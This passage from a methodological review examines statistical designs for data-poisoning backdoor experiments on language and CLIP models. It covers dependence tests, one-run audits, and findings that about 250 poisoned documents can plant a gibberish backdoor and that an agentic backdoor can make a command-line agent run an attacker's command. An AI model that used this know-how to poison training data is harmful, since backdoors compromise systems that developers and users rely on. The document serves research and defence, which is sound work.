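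Bordt and Pawelczyk call this a conceptual replication, meaning that they confirmed the earlier findings but didn't try to reproduce the numbers. One finding they list is that "0.1% of the data is enough to compromise a model". They count their experiment on memorized text as a successful replication even though the model completed 74.4% of the test passages word for word, compared with about 40% in the original study. The model had never seen the passages in that form.

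This standard is sensible for testing whether something can happen, but it is too loose for measuring a success rate, because interference could have halved or doubled the rate and the replication would still have counted as a success. The replication also doesn't show how long the backdoors last, since Bordt and Pawelczyk tested the model straight after pretraining. The earlier study found that the attacks often survive the further training that turns a language model into an assistant.

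### When experiments count as independent

Write $Y_i^{S}$ for the outcome of experiment $i$ in a run that contains the experiments in the set $S$. Bordt and Pawelczyk call $n$ experiments independent if

$$Y_i^{\{i\}} \overset{d}{=} Y_i^{\{i\}\cup T} \qquad \text{for every } i \text{ and every set } T \text{ of other experiments}$$

where $\overset{d}{=}$ means "has the same distribution as". The outcome of an experiment may vary from run to run, but the pattern of variation has to be the same whichever other experiments are present.

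As they note, this is closely related to the assumption of no interference in causal inference, under which a person's outcome depends only on that person's own treatment. Vaccine trials can violate the assumption, because people with vaccinated neighbours are less likely to catch the disease. When it holds for training experiments, the average effect of experiment $i$ on its own is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y_i^{\{i\}}\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y_i^{\emptyset}\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y_i^{\text{all}}\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y_i^{\emptyset}\bigr]$$

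so researchers can estimate it from runs that contain everything and runs that contain nothing.

Here, "independent" means only that the experiments don't interfere with each other. Unlike in the usual statistical sense, their outcomes can still be correlated within runs. Two backdoors that always succeed or fail together count as independent if each would succeed just as often without the other.

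Checking the definition in full is infeasible because ten experiments can be combined in 1,024 ways, and each combination would need several pretraining runs to show a distribution. Bordt and Pawelczyk therefore designed a test that needs less compute.

### The dependence test

The test replaces pretraining runs with short bursts of further training:

1. Take a partly trained checkpoint. They used OLMo-2-1B after 100,000 training steps.
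2. Train it for another 100 steps, with data from one experiment making up about 1% of the mix.
3. Measure the outcomes of *all* the experiments and record how much each has changed.
4. Go back to the checkpoint and repeat with the next experiment.
5. Do it once more with the data from all the experiments together, about 10% of the mix.

The results form a matrix with a row for each short run and a column for each outcome. The diagonal contains the effect of each experiment on its own outcome. If the experiments don't affect each other, the other entries in those rows should be close to zero, and the bottom row, from the run with all the experiments, should match the diagonal.

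To decide which changes are larger than chance, Bordt and Pawelczyk trained the checkpoint for 2,000 steps without any experiment and measured all the outcomes every 100 steps. They used the gap between each outcome's highest and lowest values as the margin of error on either side. A burst of 100 steps is a thousandth of the full run and takes about 3 GPU-hours, so the whole test takes around 30 GPU-hours plus measurement time.

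They first tried the test on benchmarks they expected to be related. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. Many other pairs affected each other too, and training on all the benchmarks together raised scores more, on average, than training on each alone. The test can therefore detect at least some kinds of dependence.

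The test found no interference between the experiments in the shared run. Every entry off the diagonal was small and not significant, and the bottom row was close to the diagonal. The result was similar with a much later checkpoint, with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, and with 0.1% of the data changed instead of 1%. The test left out one of the ten experiments, the one on memorized text, because that experiment works by removing passages from the data and the checkpoint had already seen those passages many times.

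### What the test can miss

The entries off the diagonal measure how training on experiment $j$ changes the outcome of experiment $i$ when $i$ itself is absent. The definition concerns what happens when $i$ is present. For backdoors the difference is serious, as a made-up example shows:

| Short run contains | Success of backdoor A | Success of backdoor B |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0% | 0% |
| A only | 80% | 0% |
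| B only | 0% | 80% |
| both | 80% | 30% |

Backdoor A badly weakens backdoor B, but the off-diagonal entries are both zero, because A can't weaken a backdoor that isn't there. The weakening appears only in the last row. That row has nine experiments, so one might strengthen a backdoor while another weakens it, and the two effects could cancel.

The margins of error seem to be wide. Bordt and Pawelczyk describe them as 95% intervals, assuming the twenty measurements are independent draws. Nine experiments give 72 off-diagonal entries, so if the intervals were exact, we would expect three or four of the entries to look significant by chance, but none of them did. Wide margins prevent false alarms but also hide small interactions, so "not significant" here means that any interaction was smaller than the margin, which might be several percentage points for a success rate.

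Some interactions might also need more time or more poison than the test allows. At 1% of the mix, 100 steps contain about 2 million tokens of poisoned data. The full run contained about 210 million for the prompt-repeating backdoor alone, spread over all of training. Testing a checkpoint that has finished 100,000 steps also can't detect interactions that arise early, while the model is still learning basic features of language. Bordt and Pawelczyk extended the bursts to 500 steps, but only for the benchmarks, and the pattern changed little.

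*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) pretrained language models on data with inserted book passages, biographies and test questions to study what models memorize. As a slower and more direct check for interference, it compared a model with all three kinds of insertion to three others trained from scratch, each with only one kind. Comparing full runs can reveal interactions that build up slowly, but it takes three more pretraining runs and can't detect interference between two insertions of the same kind.

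For data poisoning, the most important gap is that Bordt and Pawelczyk included only the prompt-repeating backdoor in the test, so it is unknown whether it affected the gibberish backdoor in the same model. Two attacks that teach a model to react to a strange string of characters seem more likely to interact than an attack and a set of maths problems, and Bordt and Pawelczyk advise care when two experiments target similar behaviour.

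Later work gives some reason for that caution. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, put eight backdoors into the same language models and then trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French, as did removing the backdoors that changed the text to capitals or lower case. Training on clean text for just as long had no such effect, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the result.

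These links appeared when the backdoors were removed, so they don't prove that the backdoors affected each other when the model learned them. They still matter for testing defences, because a defence that removes eight backdoors from one model may have removed a single shared mechanism. The eight successes would then be much weaker evidence than they appear. *Backdoor4Good* (2026), which builds triggers for useful purposes such as access control, found that several triggers in one fine-tuned language model mostly keep working, but that their effects are "not strictly compositional".

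Even a perfect test for interference would not increase the number of runs. Bordt and Pawelczyk trained one model at each size, so they can't measure how much either backdoor's success varies between seeds. Sharing the starting weights and data order makes the comparison with the original model cleaner, but it also means the result comes from only one seed.

### Randomizing what goes into a single run

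One training run can support a rigorous statistical claim if the researcher adds the right kind of randomness. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) proved this for privacy in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*. A training method is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if adding or removing one training example changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. Developers prove an upper limit on $\varepsilon$, and auditors look for a lower limit by experiment, which used to take hundreds of training runs.

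In the one-run audit mentioned earlier, a fair coin decides whether each canary (marked example) goes into the training set. The auditor then guesses that the canaries with the highest scores (those the model seems to know best) were included and that those with the lowest were left out, and may decline to guess about the rest. If the method really is $\varepsilon$-differentially private, the number of correct guesses $W$ out of $r$ satisfies

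$$\Pr[W \ge v] \;\le\; \Pr\!\left[\text{Binomial}\!\left(r,\ \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}\right) \ge v\right]$$

Suppose 90 of 100 guesses are correct. If $\varepsilon$ were below about 1.6, the binomial probability of at least 90 correct guesses would be below 5%, so the auditor can report 1.6 as a lower limit with 95% confidence. In their test on CIFAR-10, Steinke and colleagues found a lower limit of 1.8 for a method with a proven upper limit of 4.

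The lower limit stays valid even if the canaries disturb one another, because the auditor tosses the coins independently and privacy restricts how much the model can reveal about each toss, even to someone who knows the others. Interference only makes the limit less informative. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, give an extreme case, an algorithm that takes a list of zeros and ones and outputs only whether the number of ones is odd. Changing any entry changes the output, so the algorithm has no privacy, but an auditor who doesn't know the other entries can do no better than guess at random. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) likewise found that the lower limit generally falls short of the true value, and considers whether adding more examples could keep raising the auditor's confidence.

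We can't use the same guarantee to treat sixteen poisoning attacks in one run as sixteen separate runs, for two reasons.

The guarantee is a lower limit on a worst case, so an auditor who reports 1.6 when the true value is 4 is still correct. A success rate is an average, and an estimate of it can be wrong in either direction. Interference could lead a researcher to report a 60% success rate when attacks run on their own succeed 30% of the time.

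The guarantee also doesn't cover variation between runs. Keinan and colleagues describe an algorithm that publishes its entire training set with probability $p$ and otherwise publishes nothing. With $p = 0.1$ it has no privacy, but nine out of ten single-run audits would find nothing wrong. Keinan and colleagues point out that any audit with few runs has this problem. Similarly, a one-run poisoning experiment would usually miss a backdoor that takes hold in one training run out of ten.

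Choosing at random which poisons to include can still show that the poisons affected the model being tested, as in the earlier suggestion for the safety filter. Say a researcher picks forty targets, poisons a random twenty, and finds that the model gives the attacker's label to twelve of the poisoned targets and none of the others. If the poisons had no effect, all twelve would fall in the poisoned half in about one of every 44,000 random draws. This calculation requires no assumption about how outcomes in a run are correlated.

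### A proposal for several backdoors in one CLIP run

Carlini and Terzis trained a separate CLIP model for every backdoor because they couldn't rule out interference. A dependence test might show which backdoors can safely share a run. Nobody seems to have tried the proposal below on CLIP, and Bordt and Pawelczyk leave open whether their approach works for images.

Backdoors can interact in CLIP in a way they can't in a language model, because CLIP's contrastive loss compares every image with every caption in the batch, while a language model's loss on a text depends only on that text and the current weights. If poisons for two backdoors land in the same CLIP batch, training pushes the images of one away from the captions of the other. With 300 poisons per backdoor in 3 million pairs and batches of 1,024, poisons for two given backdoors would appear together in only about 1% of batches. At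 1% of the mix, the rate in the language-model test, they would appear together in practically all batches. A CLIP test should therefore use a much lower rate, or it may find interference that the full run wouldn't have.

Take four backdoors with visually different triggers and unrelated labels. Starting from a checkpoint of a clean CLIP run, the researcher would train briefly with each backdoor alone and then with all four. After each short run, the researcher would put every trigger on the test images and record how often each of the four labels comes up. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (2024), a study of image models with several triggers, distinguishes three possibilities:

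- The backdoors coexist, and each works as well in company as alone.
- One overwrites another, which would lower its success in the run with all four.
- One trigger activates another's behaviour, which would show up as the wrong one of the four labels, even in the runs with a single backdoor.

The poison count should be low enough that each backdoor succeeds on roughly half of the images on its own, since a backdoor that always works could weaken somewhat without its success rate falling. If the results differ when all four are in the same run, four more conditions, each leaving out one backdoor, would help find the cause.

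The researcher should also decide in advance how much disturbance is acceptable, say 10 percentage points, and conclude that the backdoors are compatible only if the confidence interval for the change lies entirely within that limit. If the success share varies between short runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the limit is $\Delta$, the number of short runs needed in each condition is about

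$$m = \frac{2\,(1.645+1.28)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

for a 90% chance of passing each one-sided test when there is no interference, and so about an 80% chance of passing both. With $\sigma = 15$ points and $\Delta = 10$, that is 39 runs. Five conditions with 39 runs of 500,000 pairs each would take about 110 GPU-hours, roughly the same as one full pretraining run, plus the clean run that supplies the checkpoint.

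If the backdoors passed, 32 full runs with four backdoors each could replace 128 runs with one each and save 9,600 GPU-hours. A few full runs with a single backdoor would still be worth doing, because the short test can't rule out interactions that develop slowly. The correlation within runs that weakened the one-run experiments would matter little here, because each backdoor would have one outcome in each of 32 separate runs. The usual interval for its success rate would therefore be valid, and comparisons between backdoors would be paired by run.

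## Seventy-two language models: three seeds per setting and a trend across scale

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, three in each setting, for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. Three runs are too few to measure a success rate, but the researchers mainly wanted to know whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents as models and datasets grow. Results from different settings can support each other on that question.

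### Eight configurations and three poison counts

The models come in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal because an earlier study found that it makes the best use of a fixed amount of compute. The two smallest sizes were also trained on half and on double that many tokens. Each of these eight configurations was run with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, which makes 24 settings.

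| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6, 12 and 24 billion | 0.007% to 0.0018% |
| 2 billion | 20, 40 and 80 billion | 0.0021% to 0.0005% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The backdoor makes the model write gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document contains some ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attack worked at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents and failed at every size with 100.

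### What 24 settings show together

Three successes out of three put the success rate in one setting above only about 37%. Across the eight configurations with 250 documents, however, all 24 runs succeeded. If run $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$ and the runs are independent, the probability that all of them succeed is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{24} p_i \;\le\; \bar p^{\,24}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_i$. The right-hand side is below 5% unless $\bar p$ is at least 88%. This bound doesn't require the settings to have equal success rates. By the same argument, the average success rate with 100 documents is at most 12%.

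The bound applies to the average success rate, so the rate at one model size could still be lower. If the attack always worked on smaller models but only half the time at 13 billion parameters, there would still be a one in eight chance that all three of the largest runs succeeded. To rule that out, we have to assume that the success rate changes smoothly with size.

The evidence against a fixed poison *rate* is much stronger. On the smallest dataset, 100 documents made up 0.0028% of the tokens and the attack failed. On the largest, 250 documents made up 0.00016%, a rate 17 times lower, and it worked. We can also put a limit on $\gamma$, the exponent used earlier for how the number of poisons needed grows with the dataset. The dataset grew 43-fold while the number needed stayed between 100 and 250, so

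$$\gamma \le \frac{\ln(250/100)}{\ln(260/6)} \approx 0.24$$

Under a pure rate rule, $\gamma$ would be 1. The limit is approximate because the calculation takes three failures as proof that 100 documents are too few and three successes as proof that 250 are enough.

Model size and dataset size grew together in most of these comparisons. Souly and colleagues mention that extra clean data might dilute the poison and that larger models might learn more from each example. These two effects could cancel. Only at 600 million and 2 billion parameters can we compare models that differ in data alone, over a fourfold range, and there the same calculation allows $\gamma$ to be as high as 0.66. The near-constant count is therefore better supported for models that grow along with their data than for a model of fixed size trained on more text.

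Using three seeds in every setting was also an inefficient way to divide the compute. Training compute grows with parameters times tokens, so a Chinchilla-optimal run takes about 470 times as much compute at 13 billion parameters as at 600 million. Using thirty seeds instead of three in every 600-million-parameter setting would have added only about 5% to the total compute, and it would have shown how much success varies between runs, at least for small models.

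### Perplexity in place of success or failure

The first way to save on training runs is to measure a continuous outcome, here the increase in perplexity. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. At a perplexity of 50, each token is on average as hard to guess as one of 50 equally likely options. For each model, Souly and colleagues generated text from 300 prompts with and without the trigger and calculated how much the trigger increased average perplexity. They counted an increase above 50 as a successful attack because the text was then noticeably degraded.

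They chose that threshold by judgement, but it hardly affects the final results, since the increases exceeded 200 by the end of training. The threshold matters more for deciding *when* a backdoor began to work.

An average perplexity can be misleading because perplexity has no practical upper limit. If three of 300 prompts produced text with a perplexity 20,000 higher and the rest were unaffected, the mean increase would be 200. The researchers show examples of gibberish from a 13-billion-parameter model, which makes this case unlikely, but reporting the share of gibberish responses would rule it out. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports that share for a similar backdoor, counting a response as gibberish if its perplexity was above 100.

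The choice of attack also saves compute, because gibberish is easy to detect during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests can only be tested after the model has learned to refuse them. This assumes that a test during pretraining reflects how the finished system will behave, and a later experiment shows that the assumption can fail badly. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that makes a command-line agent issue an attacker's command. After pretraining, the backdoor worked on 1%, 4% and 85% of prompts in three 4-billion-parameter models. After clean fine-tuning, which taught the models the format of a conversation, it worked on at least 84% in all three.

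### Many poison counts from one training curve

A model that will train on 500 poisoned documents in total has trained on about 250 halfway through. Researchers can therefore get results for many poison counts from one run by testing saved checkpoints. Souly and colleagues plotted attack success against the number of poisoned documents encountered so far, and found that models of different sizes acquired the backdoor after similar numbers of them.

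This gives more information than a yes or no at the end. Let $T_r$ be the number of poisoned documents after which the backdoor first works in run $r$. If it keeps working from then on, the success rate with $n$ documents is

$$\Pr[\text{success with } n] = \Pr[T_r \le n]$$

A run with $T_r = 180$ would count as a failure at 100 documents and a success at 250. With enough runs, the distribution of $T_r$ would give the success rate at every poison count.

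The assumption is that a half-finished run with 500 poisoned documents is equivalent to a complete run with 250. The half-finished model has seen half as much clean text, encountered poisoned documents twice as often, and has a learning rate that is probably still falling. The researchers trained complete models with both counts, so they could check the assumption by overlaying the curves. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned documents seen, and this relationship was more consistent in larger models.

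However, checkpoints from one run are not independent, because they share a seed, a data order and all the training up to the earlier checkpoint. Suppose we save 20 checkpoints in each of three runs, and deviations from the average curve have a correlation of 0.9 within a run. The design effect is then $1 + 19 \times 0.9 = 18.1$, so the 60 measurements give about as much information as 3.3 independent ones. An unusual run can still produce a smooth curve through its 20 points. We have only three values of $T_r$ from which to estimate the uncertainty between runs.

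### Resuming a half-trained model

Souly and colleagues saved compute in a third way by using Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published intermediate checkpoints along with the optimizer state. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter model from about halfway through its 143,000 steps, this time with poisoned data. The backdoor in these experiments switches the output from English to German. Training for 300 more steps takes about 0.2% of the compute of the full run, so the researchers could try many data mixtures.

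With poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, success again depended mostly on the number of poisoned samples the model had been trained on. But the samples were far closer together than in a realistic attack. At a rate of 0.1%, one appeared about every 2 million tokens, compared with one per billion tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model with 250 poisoned documents. The short experiment therefore leaves little time for the effect of one poisoned sample to fade before the next.

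The researchers tested some of what this leaves out:

- They started from checkpoints at 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps, using the same low learning rate and three seeds for each. All reached a high success rate after four batches made up entirely of poison, however much clean text they had already seen. With the original learning rates, the results were similar but noisier at the earliest checkpoint.
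- They varied how many poisons shared a batch. When poisons were packed more densely, the model needed more of them. The researchers suggest that it has to take a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data, which would make the count alone insufficient for dense poison.
- They continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at different speeds depending on how they had mixed in the poison, even though success had been close to 100% in every case.

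The most direct check would be to train the same model with the same backdoor twice, once from scratch and once by resuming from a checkpoint, and compare the success rates. The 72 models had the gibberish backdoor and the resumed Pythia models had the German one, so their results agree only on the general pattern. We can't use that agreement to convert a success rate from a resumed run into one for a full run.

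### The fitted relation, and where it comes from

Souly and colleagues also fitted formulas for the attack success rate as a function of dataset size $N$ and poison count $n$. They used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a simple formula that fits the data. The data came from fine-tuning two existing models and from the resumed Pythia runs, not from the 72 models.

| Setting | Fitted success rate | Poisons for 80%, $N = 1{,}000$ | Poisons for 80%, $N = 100{,}000$ |
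|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | $0.86\,N^{-0.86^{n}}$ | 30 | 34 |
| Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo | $(2/N)^{0.9^{n}}$ | 32 | 37 |
| Resumed Pythia | $0.0047^{\,0.37^{n}}$ | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The last two columns follow from the formulas. For GPT-3.5-turbo, taking logarithms twice and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln\ln(N/2) - \ln\ln(1/\text{ASR})}{\ln(1/0.9)}$$

The number of poisons needed grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. In the Pythia formula, it does not depend on dataset size.

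In the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments, success passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisons, well above the 32 to 37 that the formula gives. Rounding in the constants may explain the gap, because replacing 0.9 with 0.94 gives 54 and 63. The Pythia formula gives 3.2 "samples", which must mean batches of 1,024, since the models needed about four fully poisoned batches.

The researchers warn that many formulas fit equally well and that small changes to the data can produce a different formula. Extending the GPT-3.5-turbo formula from 100,000 examples to a trillion raises its estimate by only about nine poisons, but experiments on 1,000 to 100,000 examples can't support that prediction.

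The relation also depends on keeping the training recipe fixed. In the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments with 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisons needed for 80% success from 20 to 90, a much larger effect than that of a hundredfold increase in clean data. In the same setting, the researchers ran two seeds for most poison counts but three between 30 and 60, where results varied most. This is a sensible use of extra runs, since repeats add little where the attack always works or always fails.

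### Bands from three seeds

Souly and colleagues draw a band from the lowest to the highest of the three runs, as do Hu and colleagues. A fourth run from the same distribution would fall inside the band only half the time. The band contains the median of all possible runs 75% of the time.

Overlapping bands are weak evidence that two settings are alike. If the results follow a normal curve and the settings' means differ by one standard deviation, the bands from three runs each will overlap about three-quarters of the time. Souly and colleagues report overlap between model sizes at 500 documents. This is consistent with a constant threshold, but it would also often appear if the threshold changed moderately with model size.

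If a paper reports the mean and the band for exactly three seeds, readers can calculate the result of every run, because the middle value is three times the mean minus the lowest and highest values. The table applies this to the main experiment by Hu and colleagues. They poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion training tokens with documents that state the attacker's rule in ordinary prose, then trained the models on clean data to act as agents. One trigger was a rare string and the other was an ordinary word in a file path. An attack on a prompt counts as successful if at least one of 32 responses contains the attacker's command.

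| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 0.0%, 2.7%, 3.6% | 0.3%, 2.3%, 9.4% | 3.8%, 7.7%, 20.0% |
| Ordinary word | 0.5%, 8.2%, 30.6% | 24.4%, 47.8%, 83.5% | 87.9%, 93.5%, 96.7% |

For the ordinary word, the success rate at 1.7 billion parameters is very uncertain, but the trend with size is clear. Comparing each run with every run of a larger model gives 27 comparisons, and the larger model has the higher rate in 26 of them. If size made no difference, an ordering at least this regular would occur by chance in 3 out of 1,680 cases. For the rare string, the larger model has the higher rate in 21 of 27 comparisons, and an ordering at least that regular would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

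When the rare string was combined with poisons written as example conversations, success stayed close to zero at every model size, so Hu and colleagues' claim that success rises with size in every configuration is too strong. It also isn't clear what happens when the dataset grows with the model, because all their models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, which is 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest.

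Allowing 32 attempts per prompt also raises the figures. For the ordinary word at 4 billion parameters, the average is 92.7% with 32 attempts and 50.9% with one. The 32-attempt figure suits an attacker who gets many chances, but it makes differences between runs harder to see because their rates are all close to 100%. With one attempt, the runs range from 37% to 62%.

### Lowering the rate with one run per setting

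Researchers often cut back most on training runs when they look for the smallest amount of poison that works. Zhang and colleagues tested four attacks at a rate of 0.1% on models of five sizes, but tried lower rates only for their strongest attack, which makes the model produce gibberish. That attack still clearly worked at 0.001%, even in the finished chatbots. The study planned to release 105 checkpoints, covering seven poisoning settings, five sizes and three training stages, which implies one model per combination.

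Testing only the strongest attack is a reasonable way to find out how little poison *can* be enough. The result doesn't apply to the other three attacks, one of which had no measurable effect on safety even at 0.1%.

For gibberish, the 2024 study roughly agrees with the 72-model study. The 2024 models trained on 100 billion tokens, and the attack was clearly effective with a million poisoned tokens. The next lower poisoning rate corresponds to 100,000 tokens. In the 72-model study, Souly and colleagues found that the attack went from failing to succeeding between 168,000 and 420,000 poisoned tokens (100 and 250 documents). Document lengths differ too much between the studies to compare document counts.

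Hu and colleagues tested lower poison rates for the rare string, the weaker of their two triggers, with one 4-billion-parameter model at each. The attack worked on 8 of 1,000 prompts (0.8%) at a poison rate of 0.01% and on 14 (1.4%) at 0.0005%. They attribute the higher success at the lower rate to noise from a single seed. The same models never produced the command without the trigger, which is good evidence that a weak backdoor survived.

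The size of the drop is less certain. The 0.1% result in the comparison comes from a single seed with a success rate of 20.0%, the highest of the three in the main experiment. The three averaged 10.5%, so the plot exaggerates how steeply success falls. Even so, going from 500,000 poisoned documents to 2,500 greatly weakened the attack. The finding that 250 documents are enough to produce gibberish evidently doesn't extend to every behaviour an attacker might want to survive further training.

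### Extrapolating beyond the largest run

The largest model in these pretraining experiments has 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, which they describe as a large model, but this shows only that a roughly constant number of poisoned examples is enough in fine-tuning. If the limit $\gamma \le 0.24$ still held for a 10-trillion-token dataset, an attacker would need at most about 600 documents. That dataset is 38 times as large as the largest one tested, so the limit may not hold.

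A theory paper gives a reason to doubt such assumptions. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poisoned pretraining raises a model's perplexity on clean text. Their outcome is general quality, not attack success, and they used higher poison rates than studies of backdoors do. For a poison rate $\varepsilon$, the relative increase roughly follows a power law:

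$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Both $C$ and $a$ change during training and differ between model sizes. This was unexpected, because the simplest theory gives $a = 2$ everywhere. In that theory, a small amount of poison moves the model's parameters by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$. The clean model is at a smooth minimum of the loss, so the loss rises in proportion to the square of that distance.

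Halder and colleagues show that rare but influential examples can produce other exponents. In their simplified regression model, the exponent also depends on the amount of data per parameter. In one case, it is 1 when data are ample and 0.5 when the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data. A researcher who measured the damage at a poison rate of 1% and extrapolated to 0.0001% would predict a 10,000-fold reduction with the first exponent and a 100-fold one with the second. Applying this model to real language models requires further assumptions, and Halder and colleagues warn that the observed law may not hold at very small poison rates.

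This is consistent with the near-constant count, since a backdoor can work perfectly while leaving clean text unaffected. But it shows that an exponent fitted at one model size and stage of training may not hold at another. Zhang and colleagues proposed that developers get direct evidence by planting harmless backdoors at several poison rates in their own large training runs and testing them at the end.

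### What contrastive models can borrow

The near-constant count is a result about language models, and in the CLIP experiments 75 poisons became less effective as the dataset grew from one to three million pairs. CLIP researchers can still borrow the design. The 72-model study had such clear results because nearly every setting was all or nothing. CLIP attacks often succeed about half the time, so researchers would have to fit one model to the outcomes from all settings:

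$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1 \ln n - b_2 \ln N$$

Here $p$ is the success rate with $n$ poisons among $N$ pairs. To keep $p$ constant as $N$ grows, $n$ has to grow as $N^{\,b_2/b_1}$, so $\gamma = b_2/b_1$. Four dataset sizes from 375,000 to 3 million pairs, with three poison counts per size and three seeds per setting, would take 36 runs and about 1,700 GPU-hours, roughly half the compute of the 32-model experiment. Every run would contribute to the estimate of $\gamma$, though the success rate in any one setting would remain very uncertain.

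Comparing poison counts along a training curve is harder with CLIP than with the language models. The language models trained on each poisoned document once, while the CLIP models in the 32-model experiment trained for 30 epochs. A CLIP model has trained on every poison by the end of the first epoch, so the rest of the curve shows the effect of repetition. Points within the first epoch would correspond to different poison counts, but the model is still poor at matching images with captions at that stage.

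Resuming from a checkpoint should be easier to apply to CLIP, if someone saves the optimizer state partway through a clean run. Researchers could then add the same poisons at several stages and compare a few of the results with full runs. The batches would need a realistic share of poison, as in the dependence test proposed for CLIP.
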